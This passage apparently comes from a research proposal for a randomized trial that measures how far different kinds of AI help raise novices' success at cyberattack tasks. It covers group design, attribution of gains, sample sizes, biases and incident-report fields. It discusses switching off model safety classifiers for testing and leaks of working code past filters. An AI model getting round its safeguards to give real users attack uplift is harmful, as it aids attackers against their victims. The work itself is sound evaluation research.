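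If working code leaks to the explanation-only group, the trial could greatly overstate how much explanation helps. Suppose that 10% of people complete the task with only the internet, 15% with explanation added, and 50% with explanation and working code. If a quarter of the explanation-only group gets working code through a gap in the filter, about 24% of that group will complete the task. Explanation would then appear to add 14 percentage points instead of 5.

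The labels should also separate requests for the next step from requests for a complete solution, which *AI In Cybersecurity Education* put into one category. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* used a similar distinction to code a novice's reflections, separating delegating work to the AI from having it suggest the next logical step. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight novice machine-learning engineers repair a faulty program with ChatGPT and sorted their actions into leading the model and being led by it. That distinction would suit the debugging group, where one person may test a suggested diagnosis and another may paste in the AI's answer without checking it.

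The coded transcripts would also make the trial comparable with misuse data, once AI companies label their own records by kind of help.

### Taking the AI away

About a week later, everyone would do the same type of task on an unfamiliar system without AI, to show how much of each gain lasts. The internet-only group must take this test too, because its members will have learned something from their first attempt.

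The share of the original gain that remains is

share retained = (*A*₂ − *C*₂) ÷ (*A*₁ − *C*₁)

where *A* is the completion rate of a group that had AI, *C* is the rate of the internet-only group, and the numbers mark the first and second sessions. As an invented example, practice raises the internet-only group from 10% to 14%. The tool-writing group falls from 30% to 16% when it loses the AI, so it has kept 2 of its 20 points, or 10%. The explanation group goes from 15% to 18% and has kept 4 of its 5 points, or 80%.

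The 80% would be very uncertain because, with 199 people in each group, a 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The explanation group might have kept none of its gain, or it might have improved further. The withdrawal test should therefore rely more on step scores than on completion.

To measure the effect of leftover files separately, half of each group could keep their scripts and notes from the first session while the other half starts with an empty machine. The difference between the halves' results would show how much the files help someone who has lost access to the model.

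*How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, 2023) suggests why the trial is worth running. It analysed how 33 children and teenagers used an AI code generator while learning to program. Asking for the whole solution in one prompt went with the highest scores on writing code and the lowest on later tasks that required modifying it. The learners chose their own approach, so those who asked for whole solutions may have been weaker programmers to begin with, a problem that random assignment would avoid.

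Lasting gains also rule out testing each participant both with and without AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable code, uses this design, with each participant doing two tasks by hand and two with a model. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill and so requires fewer participants. But someone who received a good explanation from the AI would remember it, and that would improve their results in a later part of the trial without AI.

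### Dividing the credit

The five groups show what each kind of help does by itself, but an ordinary chatbot gives several kinds at once. The trial therefore needs a sixth group that gets both explanation and one kind of execution help. Tool-writing is probably the best choice, because code is easy to provide with or without an explanation. Four of the six groups would then form a two-by-two table. These completion rates are invented.

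| | Without execution help | With execution help |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 10% | 30% |
| With explanation | 15% | 50% |

Explanation adds 5 points by itself but 20 for people who also have execution help. This would make sense if novices understood little and could build little, because good advice is of limited use to people who can't act on it. Execution help adds 20 points by itself and 35 for people who also have explanation.

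The two kinds together add 40 points, and the numbers alone do not say how to divide them. If explanation comes first, it gets 5 points and execution gets the other 35, so AI helps mainly with execution. If execution comes first, each gets 20, and AI helps mainly with neither. Averaging over both orders gives

explanation: (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points

execution: (20 + 35) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It assigns 69% of the gain to execution and is a reasonable default when there is no reason to put either kind of help first.

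Some decisions may call for a different rule. A company whose users already get both kinds of help should ask what removing one would do. Here, blocking explanations would lower completion by 20 points, and blocking execution help would lower it by 35. A company deciding whether to offer explanations to people who have no execution help should instead look at the 5-point gain from explanations alone. The researchers should choose their rule for "mainly" before they see any results, and they should publish all four rates.

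Execution is ahead by 15 percentage points under every rule that treats the two kinds of help alike, whether the rule counts the effect of each kind alone (20 against 5), its effect when added second (35 against 20) or the average of the two (27.5 against 12.5). The rate for people with both kinds always cancels out, which leaves the difference between the execution-only rate (30%) and the explanation-only rate (15%). Comparing those two groups is therefore enough to find out which kind is ahead.

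The combined group is still needed to measure what share of the gain comes from each kind of help. If 80% of people with both kinds completed the task, the average shares would be 27.5 points for knowledge and 42.5 for execution. Execution would still lead by 15 points, but it would account for only 61% of the gain.

### How many people the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two completion rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of people in each group as

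*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *m* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 10% against 20%, the two terms in the brackets are about 0.99 and 0.42. Their sum squared is 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 people per group.

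By the same formula, RAND's trial could detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more, assuming 78 people per group and 20% completion without AI.

The questions in the invented two-by-two example need very different numbers.

| Question | Rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does execution help work alone? | 10% and 30% | 62 |
| Which kind is ahead? | 15% and 30% | 121 |
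| Does explanation add more alongside execution help? | A gain of 5 points and a gain of 20 | About 240 |
| Does explanation work alone? | 10% and 15% | 686 |

A trial with 199 people per group could therefore establish which kind of help works better and still miss a real effect of explanation. A non-significant result for explanation would not show that it has no effect.

Five groups of 199 would require 995 participants, which would be unusually large for the field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of human uplift. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

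A stricter standard of evidence would require an even larger sample. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers claim a new effect of AI only when the *p*-value is below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold. That would require about 338 people per group, or 1,690 in total. The stricter threshold also limits false alarms from multiple comparisons. Five groups form ten pairs, and testing each pair at 0.005 keeps the chance of any false alarm among them to at most 5%.

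Researchers also have to schedule extra people to allow for dropouts. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta scheduled 85 employees for two hours of hacking challenges, and 62 completed both stages. At that rate, researchers would have to schedule 273 people to end up with 199.

Step scores can recover some of the lost precision, because one person provides several results. These results overlap, since someone who passes one step is more likely to pass another. If *m* is now the number of steps and *r* the correlation between a person's results, they are worth

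*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent results. Ten steps with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7. A trial might then manage with well under half as many people, provided that its main question is about the average step and not about finishing the whole chain.

The largest planning risk is a wrong guess about the baseline. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been plenty, but both actual rates were below 7%. Detecting even a doubling from 6.6% takes roughly 320 people per group. A pilot with a few dozen novices would have given some warning, and a pilot for a cyber trial would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory.

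Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how people use AI. By their rule of thumb, if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should contain about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such success, which could show that something is possible. It can't show which kind of help contributes most, because that requires comparing the size of each kind's effect.

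### What could bias the comparison

Some of the problems practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues would affect the five groups unequally, and those threaten this design the most.

Models can change during a study. One practitioner planning a cyber experiment noticed more and more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. If the explanation group took part in March and the delegation group in June, the trial would partly be comparing two models. All the groups should take part over the same weeks, and the AI company should guarantee a fixed version. The biology laboratory trial added new models in August, near its end, but everyone in the AI group got them at once. The comparison with the internet-only group therefore remained fair, though the result applies to a changing set of products.

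The model would probably refuse requests for tool-writing and delegation most often, and execution help could then look weak because the model withheld it. A trial that mixes the question of what novices lack with the question of what a commercial product gives attackers answers neither well. Researchers asking the first question should switch the safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did with the safety classifiers in their trial, and those asking the second should leave them on.

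People in the internet-only group may use AI secretly. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people without AI admitted to using it occasionally. If 5% of a control group got the full benefit of AI, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 19, which is tolerable. In a cyber trial, people in the other groups may also be tempted to cheat, because someone limited to explanations can open an ordinary chatbot at home and get code. Practitioners suggest blocking AI sites on participants' machines and letting people admit to cheating at the end without penalty.

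Removing participants who cheat can bias the results. If the people who cheat are those who were stuck, the remaining participants will look more able than the original group was. The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, and a second analysis should leave out those who cheated.

Poor prompting would probably hurt the explanation group most and the delegation group least. A trial with inexperienced users could therefore find that execution matters more when the real obstacle was unfamiliarity with chatbots. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. This is a sensible minimum, but some people in the AI group still hardly used the models. Heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, the only task where the researchers could test this. Researchers should also test people's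 skill with AI beforehand and balance the groups on it, as Kelly and colleagues recommend.

Past trials have recruited students, Meta employees and national laboratory staff, who may be more capable than a low-skill criminal and have less reason to persist. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of relevant education for most of their participants, and a cyber trial could do the same with a short practical test. It might admit people who can install a program and open a command line, but exclude anyone who can already break into a simple practice system. Paying for results would bring participants' motives closer to a criminal's, but would also give the internet-only group a stronger reason to cheat.

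Because there is no placebo for a chatbot, people also know whether they have AI, and this may affect how hard they try. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group that feels disadvantaged may give up early, which would exaggerate the benefit of every kind of help. Software should record how long each person keeps working, so that researchers can distinguish people who gave up from people who got stuck.

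### What incident reports should record

A trial with volunteers on practice systems doesn't establish whether real attackers fail at the same steps. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. To be comparable with a trial, each entry should include the real-world counterpart of something the trial measures.

| Incident report | Counterpart in the trial |
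|---|---|
| The operator's skill, judged from their opening prompts | Skill test before assignment |
| Every step attempted, including failures, and where the operator stopped | Step scores |
| The kind of help received just before each step began to work | Assigned group and coded transcript |
| Model, version, software and refusals | Fixed version and record of refusals |
| Number of targets tried, and how well they were defended | Number of tasks and defence settings |
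| Time and money spent | Time limit and cost of model usage |
| Tools already available that would have done the same job | Results of the internet-only group |
| What victims or investigators confirmed, separately from what an agent claimed | Automatic scoring |
| How investigators obtained the record | Recruitment and dropouts |

Published accounts most often leave out failed attempts and the number of targets, so nobody can compare an attacker who broke into 14 companies with a novice who completed one task in five. Investigators often won't know these figures, in which case they should write "unknown" so that readers don't mistake an unreported failure for a success.

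The reports could show which of a trial's results matter most. Suppose the trial finds that delegation raises the pass rate from 10% to 50% on moving through a network, while incident reports show that four out of five low-skill attackers never get into one. The gain would then apply to only a fifth of those attackers, and help with getting in would deserve more attention.

Even complete incident reports can't replace random assignment, because attackers choose which kind of help they use. Those who delegate tasks to AI and those who ask it for explanations may differ in skill, patience or the value of their targets.

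A detailed account of how an attack worked could also help the next attacker. The public entry can name each step's ATT&CK category and the kind of help the AI gave, but leave out the commands and prompts. Paskov and colleagues describe a tiered arrangement for sensitive studies, in which vetted readers get more detail than the public. The same arrangement would let independent researchers check an AI company's labels against the original transcripts.
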